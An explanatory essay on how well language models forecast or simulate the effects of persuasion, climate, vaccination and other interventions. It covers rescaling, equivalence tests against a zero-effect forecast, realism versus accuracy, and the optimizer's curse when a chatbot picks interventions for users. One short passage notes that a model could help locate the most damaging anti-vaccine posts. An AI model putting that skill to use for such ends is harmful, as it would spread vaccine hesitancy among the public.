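Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points, and a model forecasts 2, 4, 6 and 12. The correlation between the forecasts and the actual effects is 1, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. But the forecasts are too high by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points, so the errors are as large as if the model had forecast zero every time.

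Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. In the preprint, multiplying every forecast by 0.56 cut the typical error from 10.9 percentage points to 5.3.

One can measure how much a forecaster improves on always predicting zero:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of predicting zero)

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than predicting zero, and negative for worse ones. If the forecasts are c times too large overall, a little algebra gives

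skill = r² × c × (2 − c)

where r is the correlation, measured from zero instead of from the average. When c is 1, skill is r². When c is 2, skill is 0, however high the correlation.

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated GPT-4's skill from data released by Ashokkumar's team, using the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's raw forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.81, but their skill was only 0.10, meaning they had 10% less squared error than predicting no effect every time. The formula gives a skill of 0.10 if the forecasts were about 1.9 times too large. Rescaling them raised the skill to 0.66.

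Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's forecasts by a multiplier calculated from all the other studies, so no study's own results affected its forecasts. A forecaster can do the same for a new experiment if they have results from finished experiments of the same kind. Otherwise, they don't know what to multiply by, and have no particular reason to think that a multiplier from American survey experiments applies to, say, advice about sleep.

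It isn't clear why the simulated effects were too large. One possible reason is that the model learned from the published literature, which exaggerates effects. Another is that a simulated participant processes the whole message, while many real participants skim it or are distracted.

### Choosing among interventions with the same goal

Megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions on the same outcome, provide a harder test. Ashokkumar's team gathered 15 of them, with 606 effects. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower than for the survey experiments, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

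This is what one would expect even if the model knew equally much about both. The 70 survey experiments cover very different treatments and questions, some of which matter a lot more than others. The interventions in a megastudy usually come from experts who are all trying to change the same behaviour, so their true effects are likely to be closer together. If the true effects have a standard deviation of s, and the forecasts equal the true effects plus independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

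r = s / √(s² + e²)

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points in both settings, and that someone uses the model to pick the best of 20 interventions. On average, the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these results:

| | Very different treatments | Similar interventions |
|---|---|---|
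| Standard deviation of true effects | 8 points | 1 point |
| Correlation between forecast and truth | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Forecast for the top pick, relative to the average intervention | +16.7 points | +7.7 points |
| True effect of the top pick, relative to the average intervention | +13.4 points | +0.45 points |
| True effect of the best intervention, relative to the average | +14.9 points | +1.87 points |

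When the interventions are similar, the top pick's forecast advantage is 17 times its real advantage, even though the forecasts are right on average. The highest of 20 forecasts is usually one with a large positive error, as with the significance filter in journals. The right-hand column describes the situation of a chatbot that chooses among 20 ways to encourage someone.

It makes good sense to use a language model's forecasts to decide which interventions to test in a trial, because this is still better than picking at random and takes almost no resources. Ashokkumar's team examined this use, among others.

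The same skill can help people who want to do harm. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts and still help someone find the most damaging existing ones.

### Predicting no effect as a test

Most interventions have small effects, so a forecaster can often be nearly right by predicting no effect. Shao and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who tests a model's forecasts should also test this zero-effect forecast.

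They apply this idea to equivalence tests, which researchers use to check whether a simulated effect is close enough to the real one. The researchers first choose a margin, δ, the largest error they are willing to accept. The simulation passes if the data rule out an error larger than that with reasonable confidence. The zero-effect forecast passes when

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

Here b is the effect measured in people and SE is its standard error. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of an estimate, so the forecast passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

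In one experiment, a message about other Americans' views on climate change raised people's intention to speak out by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. A forecast of zero effect passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, because 0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053, which is below the margin. Anyone could have calculated this from the human results before running a simulation. If a model also passes, its success is therefore no evidence that it can predict how people respond to the message.

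For a model, the difference between the simulated and the human effect takes the place of b, and the standard error has to include the uncertainty in both:

|simulated effect − b| + 1.645 × √(SE² + SE of the simulation²) < δ

Shao and colleagues applied both tests to the 156 comparisons with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations:

| | Zero-effect forecast passes | Zero-effect forecast fails | Total |
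|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

Of GPT-4's 58 passes, 42 (72%) were in cases where predicting no effect would also have passed. Counting passes alone, GPT-4 did worse than a forecaster who always predicted no effect, who would have passed 72 times.

The 16 other passes are much better evidence. A simulation with the same amount of random noise as GPT-4's, but no real response to the treatments, would pass only about 1.58 of those comparisons on average. GPT-4's simulation must therefore have captured something about how the treatments affect people. The excess remained when the researchers varied the calculation, which gave 10 to 22 such passes against an expected 1.00 to 1.79. They did this analysis after the fact and chose the margin by convention, but those choices are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 16 against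 1.58.

Rescaling helps here too, raising GPT-4's passes from 58 to 76, slightly more than the zero-effect forecast's 72. Of those 76 passes, 22 came where the zero-effect forecast failed.

Some of GPT-4's 98 failures may be due to imprecise human data, which can make even a perfect forecast fail the test. For a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 540 people in each group before any independent simulation can pass, and 63% of the comparisons in the archive were too imprecise for any to pass. Small experiments are therefore of little use for testing whether a model can forecast small effects.

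### Finding effects that people did not show

Another common way to score a simulation is to check whether it agrees with the human experiment about statistical significance. In Shao's analysis, 93 of the 156 human results were not significant, so someone who always predicted "not significant" would have agreed with 93. GPT-4 agreed with 91 or 110, depending on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty in its forecasts.

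*The AI interviewer* summarises a 2025 study in which Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. They reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another), but with distorted effect sizes. A simulation that found a significant effect every time would have reproduced all of these effects, so the 76% is informative only alongside the results for experiments where people showed no effect. Shao and colleagues note that Cui's team found significant simulated effects in many of those experiments.

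A few of these could be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. But simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which can make a tiny difference between groups statistically significant. For someone deciding whether to intervene, false alarms are the worse mistake, because a model that predicts most interventions will work gives no reason to leave people alone.

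### A newer model that expected too little

Language models do not always overestimate effects. Shao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, on two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. One involved 4,003 Americans and the other 3,361 people in 11 countries who already believed in climate change.

The researchers built one simulated participant from each real one, using the answers that person gave before seeing the message. Each simulated participant answered twice in separate sessions, once with the message and once without. Because the described person was the same in both conditions, the comparison was less open to the kind of drift that produced a false effect for Maya. The researchers had registered the prediction that the model would overestimate the effects.

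The message barely changed people's intention to speak out in the two experiments (by 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations), and it barely changed the intentions Sonnet simulated (by 0.028 and 0.040). Sonnet's simulations passed three of the four planned equivalence tests, but a forecast of zero effect passed all four. Two other models, Qwen and Gemma, passed for Americans' intentions with simulated effects that were small but in the wrong direction.

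The message did change the Americans' beliefs about other people, raising an index of how common they thought various climate-friendly views and actions were by 0.351 standard deviations. Among Sonnet's simulated Americans, the index rose by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. A correction designed for GPT-4, which multiplies predicted effects by 0.56, would make this prediction less accurate by lowering it to 0.036.

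Sonnet did get one part of the response right. People who had underestimated support for climate action by more should raise their estimates by more when they learn the true figure. They did, and so did the simulated participants, at nearly the same rate. One can write the average change as

average change = a + g × (average misperception beforehand)

where g is that rate and a is a shift that doesn't depend on what people thought before. The simulated participants had the same misperceptions as the real ones and nearly the same g (−0.162 against −0.182). Most of the missing change must therefore be in a. Real people raised their beliefs partly in a way that had nothing to do with how wrong they had been, and Sonnet's simulated participants hardly did.

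The belief index deserves some caution because the researchers singled it out after seeing the results. But all five models that answered those questions showed smaller effects than people did, ranging from −0.075 to 0.197. Memory of the experiment doesn't seem to have helped either, since Sonnet recognised the American experiment in all 20 checks and still badly underestimated its effect on beliefs.

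Simulations can also underestimate an effect because the simulated participants already do well without the intervention. In another experiment, groups of five people had to pool facts that only some of them knew, and an AI facilitator led them to mention 2.9 more facts out of 30. When Sonnet played all five members, the groups without a facilitator already mentioned 27.2 facts, so a facilitator could add at most 2.8. The simulated effect was 1.0. People forget to mention things, or decide not to, and an intervention that fixes this will look weak on simulated people who don't have the problem.

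Language models predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size, at least for familiar effects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments, including one that described the same choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The simulations matched the human results in all three experiments when participants decided alone. When participants discussed the choice in groups, the simulations matched the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons but were less reliable about its size. The biases tested are so well known that a model could have learned their direction from a textbook.

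### Newer models and field experiments

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, which record people's answers. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they attend a course or take their medication.

Older models could often predict the direction of a field experiment's result. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model had to choose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that the two variables were unrelated. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

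The model was almost always right about 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18%. It had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Asking again rarely corrected a wrong answer, so a consistent answer could still be wrong. The test was also fairly easy, because published papers mostly report effects and a model could often rule out the "unrelated" option without knowing anything about the experiment. The researchers removed numbers from the conclusions, so the test didn't cover effect sizes.

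In the most thorough recent test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked newer models to forecast the results of 36 economics papers, including the size of the effects. The papers include field trials of AI tutoring, help for job seekers and support for people taking HIV medication, as well as some survey experiments. One paper tests whether conversations with an AI reduce loneliness.

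Vivalt gave the models the plan that researchers had registered before each experiment and asked them to forecast each effect directly, with a range, instead of simulating participants. This is close to the prompt that worked best for Gui and Toubia. To guard against memorised results, Vivalt used only papers whose findings first appeared after each model's training data ended, gave the models no internet access, and asked them to report any results they recalled. They reported none from these papers, but did report some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their results had appeared earlier.

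These are the mean squared errors for the 21 most recent papers, in squared standard deviations:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Reduction compared with predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 | – |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 47% |

Some of the remaining error arises because each experiment measured its effects imprecisely. After correcting for this where the papers made it possible, Astra's squared error was 62% lower than the error from predicting no effect every time.

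The forecasts were also close to the right size without any rescaling. When Astra forecast an effect one standard deviation larger, the real effect was on average 0.86 standard deviations larger. The figure was 0.90 for Fable 5, and the comparable figure for GPT-4 in the 2024 preprint was 0.56. The experiments and methods differ, so newer models may not explain the whole difference, but language models clearly don't have to overestimate effects as much as GPT-4 did.

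The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. These models were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right. GPT-5.1's ranges contained only 65%. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so a model could use the width of its range to decide when to recommend a trial instead of an intervention.

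Vivalt's results are the best evidence so far that models know something about how interventions affect behaviour, and they make it hard to argue that models know only associations. But the forecasts are not always accurate enough to base advice on. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, which is excellent for a school programme that raises test scores by 0.3. The average government nudge, however, had an effect of only about 0.05, so an error of that size could easily make a useless nudge look worthwhile.

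The experiments were probably easier to forecast than most. Vivalt chose experiments with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Of more than 14,000 questions drawn from the plans, only 1,459 had a result in the papers that matched closely enough to use. The scores also pool many different interventions and outcomes, so they don't measure how well a model would choose among 20 similar interventions.

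A model that is accurate on average can still forecast a particular trial badly. In two vaccination trials, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, 2026) couldn't distinguish the errors of models fine-tuned on a pilot sample from the errors of predicting no effect.

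## Why imitating people's answers does not show what would change them

Suppose a message raises people's average support for a carbon tax by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and a researcher simulates the same experiment with a language model:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Simulation | 51.5 | 50.5 | −1 |

Both simulated averages are within 1.5 points of the real ones, which most researchers would consider an excellent match, but the message backfires in the simulation.

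An effect is a difference between two averages, so its error is the difference between their errors:

error in the effect = error with the message − error without it

Here that is −1.5 − 1.5 = −3 points, which is larger in magnitude than the effect. Errors can also cancel out. If a simulation's answers were 20 points too high in both conditions, its answers would be far off, but its estimate of the effect would be exactly right.

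Researchers often judge a simulation by how closely its answers match those of real people. For a new intervention they have little choice, because the only real answers available come from people who haven't received it. But matching those answers tests only the simulation's average without the intervention, and estimating the effect also requires the average with it.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

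*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether realistic simulations also estimate treatment effects accurately. The test used an international climate experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or a control group. One intervention told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Another asked them to imagine themselves in 2030 and write a letter to their present self.

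Afterwards, people rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies. They could also get trees planted by doing a tedious task. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* describes pages of 60 numbers on which people had to find the numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight.

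Li and Ji gave three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, including age, education, politics and household possessions. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt included its text. The models then answered as that person. For comparison, the researchers fitted two simple regressions, which are formulas that predict an outcome from the same background facts. These are the average errors for the two regressions and the three models, with every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100:

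| | Error in answers, regressions | Error in answers, models | Error in effects, regressions | Error in effects, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Policy support | 14.0 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Tree planting | 40.6 | 42.0 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| All three | 23.3 | 25.0 | 4.3 | 9.1 |

The models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' errors on answers, but 2.10 times as large on effects. Checking only the answers would have made the two methods look almost equally good.

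This comparison is unfair to the models because the regressions were fitted to the experiment's own data. Li and Ji also describe the fitting in two different ways. They say in one place that they fitted a separate regression for each condition, which would let the regressions pick up the effects, and in another that they fitted demographic regressions to everyone's records together. If the regressions ignored the intervention, they would predict effects close to zero, and the models' errors would be about twice those of predicting no effect.

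Realistic answers in a country were also a poor guide to whether the simulated effects there could be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between error in answers and error in effects was only 0.10. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic, only three were also among the ten where its simulated effects were most accurate. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because countries averaged only about 80 people per condition, and chance errors in the measured effects would weaken any correlation.

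### Choosing a prompt by its realism

A researcher who wants a better simulation will usually try several prompts and keep the one that produces the most realistic answers. Li and Ji did this with 5,093 people from the control group. The best prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people. When they used it for the whole experiment, the simulated effects became less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Gemini's average error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2.

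Another prompt first asked the model to work out the person's values, how serious they think climate change is, and how obliged they feel to act. This improved the effects in 8 of 9 combinations and cut the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, depending on the model. But it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic, so someone choosing a prompt by realism could easily have rejected it.

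Li and Ji repeated the comparison with two other climate experiments and got less clear-cut results. In one, with 5,948 people in 12 countries, the prompt with real examples cut the error in effects from 26.5 to 19.3 points. The prompt about values cut it to 4.3 but gave the least realistic answers. In the other, with 14,837 people in 27 countries, the error was about 3 points with every prompt. Choosing by realism doesn't always make the effects less accurate, but it didn't select the prompt with the most accurate effects in any of the three experiments.

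A simulation can match the distribution of real answers to each question and still contain unrealistic people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models answer 100 survey questions as Americans with given characteristics, then measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. With the main settings, every model did worse than a program that drew each answer from the real answers to that question without regard to the person's other answers.

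The researchers then adjusted the simulated answers so that the totals for each question matched the real ones. This helped, but the AI models still did worse than a statistical model that also reproduced how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related. Larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better, but still not as well as the statistical model.

### Believing and doing

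In the climate simulations, one of these links was much too strong. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with tree planting among real participants. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt, 0.49 with the real examples and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji simulated each outcome separately, so the stronger correlations didn't come from the model matching its earlier answers.

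They suspect that the models partly work out what people will do from what people will think. In the simplest version, with everything in standard deviations, the inference would be

forecast change in action = r × change in belief

where r is the correlation between belief and action. If a message strengthens belief by 0.2 standard deviations, a correlation of 0.75 gives a forecast of 0.15 for action, whereas the real correlation of 0.11 gives 0.02.

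Even the forecast of 0.02 has no good basis, because the 0.11 is only an association. Countries where the interventions changed belief more did not show larger changes in tree planting (the correlation between the two effects was −0.03). In the simulations with the prompt about values, that correlation was 0.82.

A chatbot that made the same mistake about journals would expect too many of the users it convinced to start writing.

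Part of the gap could be due to noise, since people answer questionnaires carelessly and this weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that isn't noise. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* reports a reliability of 0.93 for the belief questions, based on how closely the answers to them correlate with one another. More than 90% of the variation in tree planting would have to be noise for noise alone to shrink a true correlation of 0.39 to 0.11. That seems very unlikely for a task in which people decide whether to do real work.

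The same exaggeration appears with other models and topics. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used surveys that asked people whether they believed false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and whether they would share them. They gave a range of models the respondents' profiles and asked the same questions. These are the correlations between believing a claim and being willing to share it:

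| Topic | Respondents | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 486 Americans | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate | 377 Americans | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Politics | 708 South Koreans | 0.34 | 0.75 |

People sometimes share a claim they doubt because it is funny or signals which side they are on, but the simulated respondents rarely did. Their answers were also far too predictable. With the same prompt, their profiles explained 58% to 86% of the variation in their answers, compared with 4% to 23% for real people. The simulated figures are probably somewhat higher than a single model's would be, because the researchers averaged the answers of several models, which removes some noise. The models relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and made almost no use of information about whom the person talks to, which helped predict real people's answers.

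*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) mentions other cases, including simulated philosophers whose views on different questions are too strongly correlated. A likely reason is that written accounts make behaviour look more orderly than it is. Articles often explain what people do by what they believe, and seldom mention that someone was tired or had to collect a child from school.

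It is less clear that the exaggerated link causes the errors in effects. Li and Ji tried to weaken the link in GPT-4o-mini, using three of the interventions. When they told the model to infer views and behaviour separately, its errors on tree planting grew by 2.3 to 3.4 points. When they told it that behaviour often changes less than views do, the tree-planting error fell by 2.1 points for the message about scientific consensus, hardly changed for a message about social norms, and grew by 8.1 points for the letter from the future.

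They also rewrote the interventions, in one version attributing climate change to natural cycles. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally followed the direction of the argument, but the effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. If the model had simply derived action from belief, the effects on tree planting should have followed the effects on belief. The prompt about values also produced both the tightest link between belief and action and the most accurate effects. The exaggerated link is well established, but it can explain only part of the error in the simulated effects. The models also seem to lack information about which interventions get people to act.

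### Two vaccination trials

The climate experiment measured behaviour only with an online task. Batistoni and colleagues studied something more consequential, whether people got a COVID-19 vaccine, and took the outcomes from official records.

The Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. The Ghanaian trial assigned whole villages to see a short video. Some videos gave a health message, and others offered about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated.

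The researchers used four open models, two from OLMo 2 and two from Qwen3. Each model read a description of a participant and the treatment that person received, then gave a probability that the participant would get vaccinated. The researchers tested the models as released and after fine-tuning in three ways: on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys, on a pilot sample of 20% of the trial itself, and on the related records and then the pilot. They compared the results with the 60% of the trial that no model had trained on.

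In that part of the Swedish trial, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The models gave these estimates:

| Training | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Related studies | 8.1 | 45.1 | 20.0 | −5.0 |
| Pilot | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Related studies, then pilot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

After training on the related studies, the four models estimated the effect of the same payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. This table makes the released models look more accurate than they were. For example, the larger OLMo model predicted that an exercise about arguments for vaccination would raise uptake by 36 points, but the measured effect was 0.5 points.

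Training on related studies made three of the four models very sensitive to how the prompt described the treatment. The wording accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in their predictions, while the treatments explained only 0.2% of the variation in who actually got vaccinated. The studies also had data on actual vaccination for only two cash incentives. One had raised vaccination by 1 point, and the other seemed to lower it by 14 points because of a labelling error that the team found after the runs.

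Three of the four released models also predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education, employment and altruism, but these associations were largely absent from the real data. Their predictions seem to reflect a stereotype of who gets vaccinated, so the models could be wrong about associations as well as effects.

GPT-4o, which the team tested only as released, estimated the payment's effect at 4.2 points. This is close, but it also matches the figure in the published paper, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Training on a paper doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce its findings, though. The Swedish paper is in OLMo 2's public training data, and the released OLMo models estimated the effect at 0.2 and 0.5 points.

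### How the models copied the pilot

Fine-tuning on the pilot made the simulations look much better. In each trial, more than 80% of the simulated vaccination rates were within chance variation of the real rates. But a researcher could have done about as well by using the pilot's own rates as the forecast, with no language model.

A pilot's results are partly due to chance, and the models learned the chance part too. In the Swedish pilot, the simple difference between the payment and control groups was only 1.6 points, compared with 4.7 points in the rest of the trial. The models trained on the pilot gave estimates between 1.6 and 2.8 points, closer to the pilot's result than to the rest of the trial's.

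The Ghana pilot had only ten or eleven villages per condition, so a few unusual villages could distort the results. The larger cash offer appeared to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the villages kept for testing. The prompts named each village, and the models learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. Village names accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in the models' predictions for those villages. Knowing which pilot villages had high rates was almost useless for predicting how people in other villages would respond to cash.

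A chatbot that learns from a small group of early users could make the same mistake. It might reproduce their outcomes very well, along with whatever was unusual about that group.

### Why agreement with a noisy trial proves little

All the estimates from models trained on the pilot fell within the range that the researchers had set in advance as consistent with the human results. This sounds like a success, but the human results were too imprecise for it to mean much. On average,

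squared error against the trial = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error of the trial)²

The second term is the same for every forecaster. When it is large, good and bad forecasts get similar scores, and in a single trial a bad forecast can easily score better by luck.

Batistoni and colleagues summarised the errors over all the treatments in each trial by squaring them, averaging them and taking the square root. For a forecast of no effect in Sweden, the errors are just the measured effects themselves (4.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and −2.1), so the calculation gives

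√((4.7² + 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.8² + 2.1²) / 5) = 2.3 points

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

Because the human results are noisy, even someone who knew the true effects could score roughly as badly as the bottom row shows. Every forecast in the table is within that limit. The results therefore give no reason to think that the models learned anything about the treatments, though they don't rule it out.

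### Four questions about vaccines

Models trained on the Swedish pilot learned to tell, to a modest degree, which people would get vaccinated. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of their probabilities) were 15% to 17% lower than the scores from assigning each person their group's average vaccination rate.

The Swedish questionnaire asked four questions about attitudes to vaccination. A simple regression on the answers, fitted to the same pilot, improved the score by 17%. The useful information was in those answers, and a regression could extract it as well as a model with 32 billion parameters. Batistoni and colleagues made 72 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and a regression fitted to the same data. The model was more accurate in one comparison and less accurate in 26, and the other 45 showed no clear difference.

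A model can accurately predict who will get vaccinated but fail to predict whom a payment would persuade. Someone with a very favourable attitude will probably get vaccinated with or without the money. The Brier score barely reflects this failure, because missing a 5-percentage-point effect entirely adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the treated group's score. The models that predicted individuals best still underestimated the payment's effect.

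Good predictions of individuals can nevertheless make a trial more precise. A researcher can measure outcomes for some participants, predict them for the rest, and use the measured group to correct the predictions. In the Swedish trial, the benefit followed a simple formula almost exactly:

effective sample size / actual sample size = 1 / (1 − 0.75ρ²)

Here ρ measures how closely the predictions track the outcomes, beyond what the trial's own analysis already explains, and 0.75 reflects how many participants had only predictions. A ρ of 0.4 is equivalent to adding about 14% more participants. The gain was 15% with the best language model and, depending on the treatment, between 9% and 15% with the four-question regression. Using predictions this way is safe even if the model is badly wrong about effects, because the estimate of the effect still comes from people whom the researchers randomly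 assigned and measured.

### Would newer models, better prompts or more data help?

Neither study tested the best current models. Li and Ji used small, inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, and Batistoni's team used GPT-4o and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Stronger models can probably do better, as Vivalt's results suggest. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. In an older collection of trials of development programmes, predicting each result from the average of the other studies of the same programme and outcome gave a median error of 0.093. The comparison is rough because the two sets of trials differ, but it suggests that the models' forecasts are more than stereotypes.

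However, those were direct forecasts, not simulations of participants. They are a good reason to ask about effects directly, but they don't show that imitation has become a reliable way to find them.

The evidence on imitation by a newer model is more mixed. When Shao and colleagues simulated the American climate experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model forecast people's intention to speak out well, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since the simulated people hardly changed their beliefs about others. If the changes in their intentions and beliefs had kept the same ratio, a realistic change in beliefs would have come with a rise in intentions of about 0.15 standard deviations, but real people's intentions barely changed. This extrapolation is speculative, but it shows how an accurate forecast of one outcome can hide a mistaken idea of how people respond.

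Better prompts can help. Li and Ji's prompt about values gave the most accurate estimates of the effects in all three climate experiments. But a good prompt is hard to recognise beforehand, because the realism of its answers did not show that this one was better, and researchers needed the measured effects to see it. A researcher could test prompts on past experiments with known effects and use the best one on a new experiment, if the new experiment is similar enough to the past ones. Prompts may matter less for newer models that forecast effects directly, since Vivalt tried two alternative prompts and found little change.

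The records from related studies covered many people but few interventions. A model can learn a great deal about who gets vaccinated from thousands of participants in one experiment, but that experiment provides only one or a few examples of what a treatment does. Batistoni and colleagues suggest building a dataset in which each entry describes an intervention, its dose, its setting and the measured result. They also suggest giving models interviews and other rich text about participants, which a regression can't use. Both ideas are plausible, but their trials didn't test them. Models fine-tuned on many experiments already predict new participants' choices well in familiar tasks, but that is easier than predicting how a new intervention will affect a new population.

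For a convincing test, researchers would need to register forecasts before a trial begins, using models whose training data are known, as Batistoni and colleagues recommend. The trials would also need to be much larger than the Swedish comparison, which had 4,972 people across six groups. If about half of people get vaccinated without encouragement, a trial needs roughly 5,000 people in each group to measure an effect with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

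The model would then have to beat a forecast of no effect, the average result of similar trials and the estimate from a small pilot. It should also beat a crude rule that multiplies every change in attitude by a fixed number to get the change in behaviour. The most informative trials would be those where a message changes minds but nobody acts, or where a reminder gets people to act without changing their minds. If a model repeatedly forecast such results, that would be good evidence that its forecasts reflect what the interventions do and are not just inferred from attitudes.

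## What goes wrong when the system chooses and delivers the intervention

A wrong forecast affects nobody until someone acts on it. An AI system that compares many possible actions, picks one, carries it out on a user and learns from the user's reaction can fail in ways that a system that only forecasts can't. These failures can happen even if its forecasts are right on average.

### The option with the luckiest forecast

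Suppose a chatbot can offer an unhappy user any of 20 exercises, and none of them does anything. The chatbot's forecasts are unbiased, but each one misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point well-being scale. About half the exercises will look helpful and half harmful, and the chatbot picks the one that looks best. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the chosen exercise promises

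0 + 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points

and delivers nothing. Decision analysts call this tendency of the top pick to disappoint the optimizer's curse.

The curse gets worse with more options, and a language model can easily write more. With 100 useless exercises, the predicted gain from the top-ranked one is 7.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 9.7. These figures assume that the errors are independent. But a model that misjudges one message will probably misjudge a reworded version in the same way, and an error that all the options share doesn't affect which one ranks first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the predicted gain from the top-ranked of 20 exercises falls from 5.6 points to 4.0.

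A system like this will also intervene on almost everyone. Even if the chatbot acts only when its best forecast is above 3 points, at least one of 20 useless exercises will pass that test 97% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

The standard correction is the one that Maier's team applied to the trial of bedtime text messages, which pulls each estimate towards the average effect of similar interventions. The weight on the forecast itself is

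w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the forecast errors. If all the exercises do nothing, s is 0, w is 0, and every revised forecast is the average, which is zero. If the true effects vary by 1 point and the errors by 3, w is 0.1. The top pick then promises 5.9 points on average before the correction and 0.6 after it, and 0.6 is what it delivers on average.

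The correction often also changes which option ranks first. Suppose the true effects vary by 2 points around an average of zero. The forecast is 3 points for a familiar reminder, with an error of about 1, and 6 points for a novel exercise, with an error of about 4. The correction lowers the forecasts to 2.4 for the reminder and 1.2 for the exercise. Without it, the chatbot would choose the exercise, mainly because the forecast for the exercise is so uncertain.

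To use the formula, one needs to know s and e, and both have to come from past trials of similar actions.

### When a model treats its own advice as evidence

Suppose that 30% of the clients at a counselling service are anxious. The counsellors, who can see and hear their clients, offer a breathing exercise to 80% of the anxious ones and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 clients, 240 anxious people and 70 others get the offer. A model trained on transcripts of the sessions learns, correctly, that a client who gets the offer is probably anxious:

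P(anxious | offer) = 240 / (240 + 70) = 77%

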